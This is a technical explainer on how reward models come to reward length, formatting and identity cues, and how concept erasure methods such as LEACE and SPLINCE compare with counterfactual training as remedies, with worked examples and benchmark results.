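# Removing spurious signals from reward models: concept erasure compared with counterfactual training

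## How reward models come to reward length, style and identity, and the two remedies

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number that estimates how good the response is. Developers of language models need this score because much of what people value in a response, such as clarity, tact and the right amount of detail, can't be checked against an answer key. They use it in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a language model to produce responses that earn higher scores. In best-of-N selection, they leave the model unchanged, sample N responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. In both cases, flaws in the scoring affect the responses that users see.

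One well-documented fault of reward models is that their scores depend on attributes that should not count. They score answers higher for being long or using bullet points, and signs of a person's identity can also change the score. Researchers have tried two remedies. Concept erasure edits the trained model's activations to remove the unwanted attribute. Counterfactual training retrains the model so that the score stays the same when only that attribute changes.

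### From preference pairs to a score

Training starts from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt x and two responses, one of which a person or an AI judge has picked as the better: the chosen response y_c and the rejected response y_r. Nobody assigns scores by hand. Training has to find scores that account for the picks, and it does so through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability:

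P(y_c beats y_r) = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. The training loss for a pair is −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), which is small when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one and large when it scores lower.

Developers usually build the network from an existing language model. Such a model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector of numbers, often several thousand, which one layer after another updates. For a reward model they replace the last layer, the one that predicts the next word, with a reward head that outputs one number. The head takes the final hidden state h, usually the vector of the last token, and computes

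r = w·h + b

Here w holds one weight for each coordinate of h, and b is a constant. The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, which is w·(h_c − h_r) because b cancels. Training can therefore give weight to any difference between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses that recurs across the data.

### How length gets a weight: a small invented example

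Suppose h has two coordinates. The first is 1 if the response has no obvious errors and 0 otherwise. The second is the response's length in hundreds of words. The preference set has twenty pairs. In ten of them, the responses are equally long and one contains an obvious error. The annotators choose the response without the error in nine of these ten pairs. In the other ten, one response contains an error too subtle to show up in h, and the lengths differ by 100 words. The annotators always choose the correct response, which happens to be the longer one in six of these ten pairs.

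The total loss is

−9 log σ(w₁) − log σ(−w₁) − 6 log σ(w₂) − 4 log σ(−w₂)

and it is lowest where σ(w₁) = 0.9 and σ(w₂) = 0.6. That gives w₁ = ln 9 ≈ 2.20 for soundness and w₂ = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 for length. No annotator cared about length. It earned a weight because, in the second ten pairs, it was the only thing in h that went along with their choices. Twenty thousand pairs in the same proportions would give exactly the same weights, so more data of this kind is no cure.

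Even with a modest weight of 0.41 on length, the longer of two responses that differ in h only by length always scores higher. Best-of-N selection therefore always favors the longer response, although the original tendency was only six in ten. The effect also grows with the difference in length. An obvious error lowers the score by 2.20 points and 600 extra words raise it by 2.43, so a long flawed answer can outscore a short sound one.

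In real networks, information about length lies along directions that mix many coordinates. Training changes the layers below the head along with w, so a useful cue can become more prominent in h as training goes on. The pattern is still recognisable. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested an 8-billion-parameter reward model on three answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, which named quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement", which makes the answer wrong, lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

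The imbalance in real preference data is about as mild as in the invented set. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites counts by Singhal and colleagues showing that longer responses win between 56% and 63% of comparisons in publicly available preference data. Reward models trained on such data show a strong correlation between length and score. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a widely used training set released by the company Skywork. When only one response had list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also treats cruder cues, such as paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type, as possible sources of bias, and measures each by counting.

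Reward models can come to depend on identity in the same way. If responses in one dialect lose more often in the preference data, for reasons that h does not capture, the reward model gives the dialect itself a negative weight. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists discrimination between demographic groups among the biases that spurious correlations produce in RLHF, along with length bias and sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of truth).

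### What makes a concept spurious

An attribute is spurious if it affects the score but should not count towards quality. It is usually easy to agree that identity should not count, but harder to agree about length and style, because a longer answer often contains more information and a list can be easier to follow than a paragraph.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition. Given a list of features that a response can have, a feature is spurious if the expected true quality of the response doesn't vary with it when the prompt and every other feature on the list are held fixed. Otherwise it is relevant. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the list and on the collection of responses. Length, for example, may well be spurious if the list includes informativeness, but it is relevant if the list doesn't, because it then serves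 as a proxy for informativeness. Preference data alone cannot determine which features are spurious, since many different reward functions fit the same set of comparisons.

Human judgements give a rough check on reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues had people compare pairs of responses in which one version had more of a given feature: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. Averaged over the five, the feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's. The reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on vague and jargon-heavy answers, but only about 15% of the time on lists, which people also like. Removing all influence of list formatting would therefore move the scores away from human preference in those cases, so one rule is unlikely to suit every concept.

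### Two remedies

The first remedy, concept erasure, changes the model's activations each time it scores a response and leaves the trained weights unchanged. The researcher collects responses with and without the concept, records their hidden states, and finds the direction in which the two groups differ. The component of h along that direction is then removed before h reaches the reward head, so the weight w has along it no longer affects the score. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) does this at the final hidden state. For length, it finds the direction by comparing verbose and concise correct answers to the same maths problems. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) works in earlier layers. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks activations down into more interpretable features, and sets to zero the ten features that respond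 most strongly and consistently to Markdown, the markup behind headings, bold type and bullets.

The second remedy, counterfactual training, is based on counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one response that differ, as far as possible, only in the spurious concept. For example, one version might name three benefits of exercise in a sentence, and the other might put the same three in a numbered list. Bharadwaj and colleagues have a language model rewrite a rejected response so that it shows the unwanted feature, then add a training example in which the original chosen response is preferred to the rewrite. Wang, Zhao and colleagues point out that a response of length 100 has no obvious counterpart of length 50. Instead of rewriting responses, they sort the training responses into bins by length and add a penalty to the loss that grows as the distribution of scores differs more between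 bins.

| | Concept labels | Edited pairs | Access to weights | Training run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept erasure | For a sample of responses | Useful for finding the direction, not strictly necessary | Enough to read and change activations | None for the reward model |
| Training on counterfactual pairs | To decide which responses to rewrite | Yes | Enough to update the weights | Yes |
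| Training with a penalty | For every training response | No | Enough to update the weights | Yes |

Neither remedy is available to someone who can only get scores from a reward model through an interface. For those who have the weights, erasure takes much less work, and SteerRM found its features with 500 matched pairs. Labels on ordinary responses could be used instead of pairs, but ordinary long answers differ from short ones in more than length, and the direction that separates them would include those other differences. Both remedies therefore depend on being able to change one attribute of a text and nothing else, which language models do imperfectly when they rewrite text. Bharadwaj and colleagues partly correct for this when they measure bias. They rewrite each response twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it, and compare the two rewrites, so that both versions contain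 the rewriting model's side effects.

### How researchers measure reward accuracy

Either remedy can reduce a reward model's ability to identify the better response along with its biases, so researchers need to measure that ability. The usual measure is reward accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the better response gets the higher score. With two responses per prompt, random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

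*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the test, with 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, focus (whether an answer stays on topic) and ties. In the first five, each prompt comes with one correct response and three wrong ones, and the model earns credit only if it scores the correct one highest, so random guessing gives 25%. The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Its score depends on whether every right answer beats every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domains. Across 113 reward models, it correlated at 0.87 with average performance on other tasks when the reward model picked the best of 16 candidate answers, so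 it is a reasonable guide for that use.

None of the six domains varies length or formatting while holding the content fixed, and RM-Bench does. Liu and colleagues took correct and incorrect responses to prompts in chat, code, maths and safety, and produced each in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed with Markdown. Every correct version then meets every incorrect version, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. They group these into three splits by which side has the showier style:

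| Correct response | Against a concise wrong one | Against a detailed wrong one | Against a detailed wrong one with Markdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A bias towards long, formatted text helps the model choose the right answer on Easy but pushes it towards the wrong one on Hard. A model whose scores did not depend on style would do about equally well on all three, so the drop from Easy to Hard measures style bias. The measure is slightly imperfect because the concise versions are summaries, which leave things out. In the chat domain they average 40 tokens, against about 350 for the detailed correct answers. Still, the competing response is wrong, so a good reward model should generally score it lower.

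One benchmark is not enough to judge a reward model. Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained one in the ordinary way from Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using Skywork's preference data. It scored a respectable 77.4% on RewardBench 2. On RM-Bench, it scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard, and the Hard score is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

### The biases in current strong models

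Better data has considerably narrowed the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a family of reward models on 26 million preference pairs that people and language models had checked. The standard 8-billion-parameter model, built on Llama 3.1, reached 97.0% on Easy and 86.5% on Hard, and an experimental version with additional corrected pairs reached 93.5% on Hard. *Skill-RM* (2026), which presents a newer method based on a language-model judge, lists the standard model slightly ahead of that method's best result on RM-Bench, 92.8% to 91.5%. Curation seems to require a capable model, since the smallest in the family, with 0.6 billion parameters, was trained on the same data but reached only 54.8% on Hard, against 90.3% on Easy.

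A reward model can score highly on RM-Bench and still be influenced by length. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including the standard 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, on school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. For each problem they prepared an incorrect answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477. If length had no influence, both correct versions would beat the incorrect one equally often. That was not true of any of the five models. The oldest rewarded padding, while several of the newer ones penalised it enough to score short wrong answers above long correct ones. Fein and colleagues link this reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for verbosity.

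On RewardBench 2, the same Skywork model's scores still rise with length, with a rank correlation of 0.27 (the oldest model's is 0.61). This is compatible with the maths result because that test holds correctness fixed, while longer answers in a mixed collection may be better on average. A raw correlation cannot separate a length bias from accurate scoring. Pushing the overall correlation to zero would lower the scores of long answers further, although the model already gives them lower scores when the only difference is padding.

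## What linear erasure guarantees: the mathematics

If concept erasure is applied at the final hidden state and the reward head is linear, a theorem guarantees that responses with the concept and responses without it get exactly the same average reward. The theorem covers only averages, but best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning depend on more than the average reward.

### Linear guardedness

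Let h be the final hidden state of a response, and let z be 1 if the response has the concept (list formatting, say) and 0 if it doesn't. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average hidden states of responses with and without the concept, and let δ = μ₁ − μ₀ be the difference-of-means direction. A linear predictor predicts z from c + u·h, where c is a number and u is a vector, and a loss function measures its error. The theory covers all convex losses, for which the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the separate losses. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, are both convex.

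Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, define linear guardedness as follows: h linearly guards z if, for every convex loss, the best linear predictor does no better than the best constant, which ignores h altogether. Nobody could check this by trying every predictor and every loss. Their main theorem makes that unnecessary, because it proves that these four conditions are equivalent:

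- h linearly guards z.
- The groups have the same average hidden state, so δ = 0.
- Every coordinate of h has zero covariance with z.
- Every linear function of h has the same average in both groups.

Suppose the two group averages, μ₁ and μ₀, are equal, and take any linear predictor c + u·x. Because the loss is convex, the predictor's average loss within each group is at least the loss of its average prediction there. That average prediction is c + u·μ₁ in one group and c + u·μ₀ in the other, which are equal. A constant predictor that always gives this value therefore does at least as well as the linear one.

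The other direction needs only cross-entropy loss. Suppose no linear predictor beats the best constant prediction, which is p, the share of responses that have the concept. Then moving u slightly away from zero can't lower the loss, so the slope of the loss with respect to u is zero at u = 0. This slope is the average of (p − z)h, which equals −Cov(h, z). Since Cov(h, z) = p(1 − p)δ, δ is zero too. The fourth condition follows because the average of u·h in a group is the dot product of u with the group's average.

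An affine edit multiplies h by a matrix P and adds a constant. After the edit, the covariance with z is P·Cov(h, z), so the edit achieves linear guardedness exactly when this product is zero. The edit has to delete one direction, δ, when there are two groups, and at most k − 1 directions when there are k groups.

### From INLP to SPLINCE

For a two-group concept, most of the known methods make edits of the form

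h′ = h − [a·(h − μ) / (a·d)] d

where μ is the average of h over all responses. The vector a is the direction along which the edit measures the concept, and d is the direction it subtracts. (Some methods leave out μ, which shifts every score by the same amount and so changes no comparison.) After the edit, the gap between the groups is δ − [a·δ / (a·d)] d. This is zero only if d points along δ. Guardedness therefore fixes the direction to subtract but leaves a free, and the methods differ mainly in how they choose a.

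A small example, with numbers from Belrose and colleagues, shows the difference. Let q be the quality of a response and t its style, each +1 or −1 and independent of the other. The hidden state is h = (q, q + t), whose second coordinate mixes quality with style. Here δ = (0, 2), so the two style groups differ on average only in the second coordinate.

**Iterative null-space projection (INLP).** In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) train a linear classifier to predict the concept, then delete the component of h along the classifier's weight vector. They repeat both steps on what remains until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. The name comes from the null space of the weights, which is the set of vectors the classifier scores as zero.

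One round of INLP is rarely enough, because the classifier's weights usually don't point along δ. A least-squares classifier has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of h. In the example, the second coordinate minus the first is exactly t, so the weights are (−1, 1). Deleting that direction turns both coordinates into q + t/2, which still contains style. A second classifier predicts style from this with 75% accuracy, so INLP deletes the one remaining direction. This removes all the information in h about quality, even though quality was unrelated to style.

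**Difference-of-means projection.** Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, set both a and d to δ. In their tests on word vectors, one such projection achieved what INLP needed 10 to 15 projections to do. INLP's extra rounds improved some measures of bias and word similarity, but random projections added after the difference-of-means projection produced the same improvements, so the improvements had little to do with finding more of the concept. In the example, the method deletes the second coordinate and leaves (q, 0).

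**R-LACE.** Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) treat erasure as a game in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*. One player chooses a projection that deletes a fixed number of directions, and the other chooses the best linear predictor of the concept from what is left. For linear regression they solve the game exactly, and the direction to delete is the covariance of h with the concept, which is again δ. For logistic regression they find no formula, so they enlarge the set of projections to its convex hull, which makes the problem well behaved, and improve the two players' choices in turn by gradient steps.

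"Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" compared R-LACE with INLP on short biographies encoded by BERT, an early language model. A linear classifier predicted the person's gender from the original vectors with 99.3% accuracy. One INLP projection lowered this only to 99.0%, while one R-LACE projection lowered it to 52.5%, about the accuracy of always guessing the majority gender. INLP needed about 100 projections to reach that level, and by then accuracy at predicting the person's profession had fallen from 79.1% to 71.9%. With the single R-LACE projection, it was 78.9%.

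**LEACE.** Difference-of-means projection and, in general, R-LACE are orthogonal projections, which means that a and d are the same. This seems natural, since an orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point of the space that remains. But guardedness doesn't require the edited points to lie in any particular space. It only requires P to send δ to zero. Belrose and colleagues ask which affine edit does this with the least mean squared change to h, and their answer is

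h′ = h − Σ^(1/2) Π Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

The factor Σ^(−1/2) whitens the data, transforming h so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Π is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened covariance between h and the concept, and Σ^(1/2) undoes the whitening. For two groups, this simplifies to the general form above with a = Σ⁻¹δ and d = δ, so LEACE measures the concept as a least-squares classifier would and subtracts along the difference of means.

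The mean squared change shows why this edit is the smallest. With d = δ, it equals |δ|² · Var(a·h) / (a·δ)² for any a, so the best a is the direction with the least overall variance for a given gap between the groups. Before whitening, the variance differs between directions, so finding the best a means balancing the gap against the variance. After whitening, every direction has the same variance, so the best a is the whitened δ, and an orthogonal projection is optimal. The full theorem covers all affine edits and any number of groups. The same edit is also the smallest however the coordinates of h are weighted, so there is no need to decide in advance which of them matter.

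In the example, a·h is proportional to t, so LEACE subtracts exactly t from the second coordinate and leaves (q, q). *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that difference-of-means projection gives the same result as LEACE when the data are already white, meaning that h has mean zero and identity covariance. The hidden states of language models generally are not white.

LEACE needs more data than difference-of-means projection. A hidden state with 4,096 coordinates has a covariance matrix with over 8 million distinct entries, and 1,000 responses are too few to estimate them reliably. With so few responses, some direction will separate the two groups perfectly by chance, and LEACE will pick it up because its formula favours directions with low variance and well-separated groups. Belrose and colleagues fitted their edits to language models on about 4 million tokens. For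 a few hundred matched pairs, difference-of-means projection, or LEACE with a regularised estimate of Σ, is probably safer.

**SPLINCE.** None of these methods takes account of what the hidden state is for. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition. Let y be a label for the task (for a reward model, a rating of true quality) and let γ = Cov(h, y). Their edit has to send δ to zero and also leave γ as it was. Among the edits that do both, SPLINCE is the one with the least mean squared change. For a two-group concept and a single label, it again subtracts along δ, but measures along

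a = Σ⁻¹δ − κ Σ⁻¹γ, with κ chosen so that a·γ = 0

This makes a·h uncorrelated with y, so the part the edit subtracts has no linear relation to quality. SPLINCE and LEACE make the same edit when the best linear estimates of the concept and of the label are uncorrelated, as in the example. They differ when better responses tend to have the concept, which is the usual problem with length. If γ and δ point in the same direction, no edit can satisfy both conditions.

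*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) derives the LEACE and SPLINCE conditions from one covariance-based framework. It also warns that keeping only the size of γ is weaker than keeping γ itself. An edit could leave quality as prominent in h as before but move it to another direction, where an existing reward head would give it the wrong weight.

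| Edit | Measures along (a) | Subtracts along (d) | Example after the edit | Mean squared change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INLP, first round | Σ⁻¹δ | Σ⁻¹δ | (q + t/2, q + t/2) | 0.5 |
| INLP, run to the end | Two directions in turn | The same two | (0, 0) | 3 |
| Difference of means | δ | δ | (q, 0) | 2 |
| LEACE | Σ⁻¹δ | δ | (q, q) | 1 |
| SPLINCE, with q as the label | Σ⁻¹δ, minus any part that predicts q | δ | (q, q) | 1 |

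The first row has the smallest change only because it doesn't achieve guardedness.

### When the choice of eraser matters

Anyone who retrains the reward head after the edit can largely ignore these differences. Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections delete the same directions, linear models trained on the results without regularisation make the same predictions, provided the training loss has a unique minimum. This is because each set of edited vectors is an invertible linear transformation of the other, so any head for one set has a counterpart for the other that gives identical scores. In the example, a new head can recover only q from either (q, 0) or (q, q).

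Regularisation breaks the equivalence. Different edits leave the remaining information at different scales, and a penalty on large weights favours information at a larger scale because using it requires smaller weights.

If the head stays frozen, the choice matters a good deal. Put an edit with d = δ into the head's formula r = w·h + b, and the new score is

r′ = r − (w·δ) · [a·(h − μ) / (a·δ)]

The factor w·δ is the average bias, the gap in average reward between the two groups. The bracketed term estimates how strongly this response shows the concept. Erasure at the final layer therefore corrects the score by the product of these two terms. All the guarded erasers use the same bias but estimate the concept differently. If the estimate also reflects quality, the correction removes quality from the score.

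Suppose the head in the example uses only the second coordinate, so that r = q + t. After LEACE, the score is q, as desired. After difference-of-means projection, the score is 0 for every response, because the method treats the whole second coordinate as style and removes it. The score then contains no information about quality, though the hidden state still does.

Real networks show the same pattern. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from the input to every layer of Meta's language model LLaMA 7B, without retraining. The model's loss in predicting text rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE. With spectral attribute removal, which extends difference-of-means projection to more than two groups, it rose to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 from predicting words by their frequency alone. Deleting the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69. Part of speech matters much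 more for predicting text than list formatting does for judging it, so erasing list formatting would probably harm a reward model less, but the ranking of the two methods should carry over.

### What follows for reward models

The reward is a linear function of the final hidden state. By the theorem's fourth condition, a guarded edit to that state gives the reward the same average in both groups and zero covariance with the concept. This holds for every w, so it covers a frozen head and any later refit. *Null It Out* already used this structure, dividing a network into an encoder and a last linear layer and applying the erasure between them.

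The guarantee holds only for the responses used to compute the averages. Fein and colleagues find a length direction from verbose and concise answers to maths problems, so the theorem covers answers like those. On other prompts, the average difference between long and short answers may point in a different direction. A policy trained against the edited reward model will also write responses unlike those used to find the direction.

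Erasure at an earlier layer carries no such guarantee, because the layers above it are nonlinear. For example, a coordinate might always be 0 for plain text, and +1 or −1 with equal chance for text with lists. Its average is 0 for both kinds of text, so no linear predictor does better than a constant. But two ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, can compute the coordinate's absolute value, which is 0 for plain text and 1 for text with lists. The concept can therefore be fully recovered a layer or two further up. This is why Ravfogel and colleagues recommend, in their R-LACE paper, passing erased vectors only to linear layers. Edits to earlier layers, such as SteerRM's, may still work, but only experiments can show whether they do.

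Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE throughout a network in a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit the edit at one layer, apply it, run the edited activations through the next layer, and fit the next edit to the output. Fitting all the edits on the unedited model and then applying them together may fail, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. An edit that measures along one direction and subtracts along another can also make vectors longer, and in some models the activations grew until the output broke down. Mixing in some of the orthogonal projection stopped the growth without losing guardedness.

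### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem is about averages over a whole dataset, but a reward model is used to compare responses to the same prompt. Suppose lists raise the score by one point on how-to questions and lower it by one point on personal questions, and the two kinds of question are equally common. Lists then have no average effect, so a final-layer edit doesn't change the scores, and best-of-N selection will still favour lists on every how-to question. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed the same problem when they introduced INLP. A whole set of biographies can be guarded for gender while gender remains predictable among the nurses, so they trained each round's classifier on one randomly chosen profession. A reward-model version could treat each combination of prompt type and style as a separate group, but this would delete more directions.

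The guarantee is weaker for continuous concepts such as length. Belrose and colleagues show that LEACE then guards only against ordinary linear regression, which is trained with squared error. Zero covariance forces two groups to have equal averages, but it doesn't force averages to be equal across the values of a continuous concept. For example, if short, medium and long responses are equally common and have average rewards of 0, 1 and 0, reward has zero covariance with length even though medium responses are favored. Sorting responses into length bins restores the full theorem for differences between bins. However, erasing ten bins can remove up to nine directions, while erasing a single length variable removes one, and each extra direction may contain useful information.

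Two styles can also have equal average rewards but different spreads. Suppose that after perfect erasure, plain and formatted responses both have normally distributed rewards with mean 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for plain responses and 2 for formatted ones. If we compare a random response of each style, each wins half the time, so a test based on such pairs would find no bias. But 2.3% of plain responses score above 2, compared with 15.9% of formatted ones, and scores above 4 are about 700 times as common among formatted responses. Best-of-N selection will therefore return mostly formatted text, and more so as N grows. An affine edit designed to equalize averages can't be relied on to fix this. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) instead trains a projection to match the groups' whole distributions. It applies LEACE first because approximately matching the distributions did not by itself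 ensure equal means.

Accuracy is not a convex loss, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Suppose every plain response scores 0, while 90% of formatted responses score 1 and the other 10% score −9. Both groups average 0, but a cut-off at 0.5 correctly identifies the style of 95% of responses if the groups are the same size. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out that a few outliers can pull an average away from where most of the points are. They propose a version of their method that uses a multidimensional median instead, but this median is too slow to compute exactly for large vectors.

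*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) works out what an eraser must achieve to protect decisions. A log-linear model is a linear model whose outputs go through a softmax, the function that turns several scores into probabilities. Representations are log-linearly guarded when no such model can predict the concept better than a constant does. The paper also defines a version in terms of accuracy. If two groups are equally common and no linear classifier beats chance by more than ε, its bound implies that the share of responses passing any linear cut-off differs between the groups by at most 2ε. In the unequal-spread example, guessing "formatted" whenever the score is above 2 is right 56.8% of the time, 6.8 points better than chance, and the pass rates differ by 13.6 points, exactly the limit. The bound is small only if accuracy is near chance,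 which has to be measured after the edit because equal averages don't ensure it.

When a classifier has more than two possible outputs, even log-linear guardedness does not stop its predictions from revealing the concept. Suppose there are four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane, and only the top-right and bottom-left clusters have the concept. With suitable proportions, no linear model can predict the concept. But a four-class linear classifier with weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) identifies the quadrant, which determines the concept. On the BERT biographies, after erasure with R-LACE, Ravfogel and colleagues trained classifiers to leak gender through their predicted class, and four to eight classes were enough to recover it almost completely. When the classifier chose between only two professions and was not trained to leak gender, its predictions revealed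 very little about it. A reward model with one linear score has no set of classes to leak through. One that scored several qualities separately and combined them by a nonlinear rule could reveal the concept in this way, even if each score had passed the test of equal averages.

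## What counterfactual invariance requires, and how training tries to produce it

Counterfactual invariance requires that a response's score stay the same when the concept changes and nothing else does. This is a condition on each response, whereas a guarded edit equalises the average reward of responses with the concept and responses without it. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea to formalise a common test of text classifiers, in which the tester changes "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review and checks whether the predicted sentiment changes.

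### The definition, and what it discards

Let T be a prompt together with its response, and let Z be the spurious concept. T(z) is the version of T that would have existed if Z had taken the value z and all else had stayed fixed. A reward model r is counterfactually invariant to Z if

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all values z and z′ of the concept

except perhaps in cases that have probability zero. Veitch and colleagues wrote the definition for predictors in general, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues applied it to reward models. It is much stricter than equal averages. The reward model that adds a point for lists on how-to questions and subtracts one on personal questions has no average bias, but a list changes the score of every response, so the model is not invariant at all.

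"All else" can't include the things that the concept itself brings about. Veitch and colleagues therefore divide a text into three parts:

- the part that the concept does not affect
- the part that the concept affects, but that has no influence on the label
- the part that the concept affects and that does influence the label

In one of their examples, the label is whether readers mark a product review as helpful, and the concept is the review's sentiment. Very enthusiastic reviewers may write longer, more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. The extra detail then belongs to the third part.

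A predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends only on the part that the concept does not affect. It must ignore the third part even if that part would improve its predictions everywhere. Suppose a 400-word answer has room for a worked example that a 150-word version must leave out. The example makes the longer answer better, but a reward model that is invariant to length cannot score the answer higher for including it. This loss is probably small for a concept like the writer's dialect and may be large for length.

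### What invariance implies for ordinary data

Ordinary datasets contain only one version of each response, so nobody can use them to check counterfactual invariance directly. Veitch and colleagues derive the statistical pattern that an invariant predictor must show, which depends on how the data arose.

| How the data arose | What an invariant score must satisfy |
| --- | --- |
| The text influences the label, and a hidden common cause links the concept and the label | Independent of the concept |
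| The text influences the label, and the dataset includes examples depending on their concept and label | Independent of the concept among examples with the same label, provided the concept tells us nothing about quality beyond this link |
| The label influences the text | Independent of the concept among examples with the same label |

Product reviews illustrate the first row. People who review books may be more cheerful than people who review clothes, and book buyers may be more likely to click "helpful". Sentiment and helpfulness are then correlated, but the part of the text that sentiment doesn't affect remains unrelated to sentiment. Film reviews illustrate the last row. A reviewer's rating influences the words of the review, and fans of romantic comedies may give higher ratings than fans of horror. Praise is then more common in reviews of romantic comedies, even if genre has no effect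 on how a reviewer with a given opinion writes. Among reviews with the same rating, praise is equally common in both genres.

Annotators read the responses before choosing between them, so the text influences the label and the first row seems to apply to preference data. If a developer then filters the comparisons by length and outcome, the second row may fit better. The choice of row matters because the two kinds of independence are generally incompatible. Veitch and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise clothing reviews, where the product category influences the text, and found that a penalty encouraging the wrong kind of independence made the classifier more sensitive to swapped positive and negative adjectives.

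These results also assume that nothing else links the concept to the part of the text it doesn't affect. This assumption is doubtful for length, because a stronger language model may write answers that are both longer and more accurate. Accuracy and length would then be correlated in the data even if neither causes the other. A reward model that scored only accuracy would be invariant to length but not independent of it, and forcing independence would make it worse at judging accuracy. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure discards more information than necessary in such cases.

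### Why independence is not enough

Where the assumptions hold, independence is necessary for invariance but not sufficient. Suppose a reward model passes half of all plain responses and half of all formatted ones. These pass rates are possible if formatting never changes the verdict. They are also possible if formatting changes every verdict, for example when how-to and personal questions are equally common and the model passes how-to answers only with a list and personal answers only without one.

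A pass-or-fail verdict can respond to a two-valued concept in four ways: always pass, always fail, pass only with the concept, or pass only without it. The pass rates with and without the concept don't determine how common each way is. If both rates are 50%, the share of responses whose verdict doesn't depend on the concept could be anything from 0% to 100%. More generally, Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that no set of independence conditions puts a lower limit on this share.

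Fawkes and Evans also prove that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant function can use only variables that the concept does not affect. If the concept affects every variable, only constant functions are invariant. An exception would be a variable that is 0 or 1 for plain text and to which formatting adds exactly 2. Formatting changes the variable but not whether it is even, so a score based on evenness is invariant. Text may well be an exception too, since putting three sentences into a list can leave every word in place. But relying on this requires knowing what the edit does to the text, which ordinary data can't establish.

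Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, reach a more favourable result under stronger assumptions. They treat a text as generated from hidden variables and aim to recover those that are independent of the concept. They prove that this is possible if the probability of every event that depends on the other hidden variables changes with the concept. A reward model trained on the recovered variables is then counterfactually invariant. The example of how-to and personal questions violates their assumption, because passing depends on formatting but is equally likely with and without it. And if accuracy is correlated with length in the data, their definition makes accuracy one of the variables to discard.

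### Penalising dependence on the concept

The causal reward model of Wang, Zhao and colleagues tries to produce invariance through independence. With responses sorted into length bins, its loss is

−E[log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))] + λ Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′)

The first term is the usual preference loss. P_m is the distribution of scores in bin m, the sum runs over pairs of bins, and λ sets the strength of the independence penalty. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two sets of scores is the largest difference in average value that any function in a chosen family of smooth functions has across the two sets. With the commonly used Gaussian family, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It is therefore sensitive to differences in spread, which can remain after an edit that matches only the averages.

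They also test a conditional version, which applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses. Suppose that chosen responses score 1 and rejected ones score −1 at every length, and that 60% of long responses are chosen but only 40% of short ones. Long responses then average 0.2 and short ones −0.2. The unconditional penalty pushes the model to reduce this difference, while the conditional penalty is zero because scores don't vary with length within either group.

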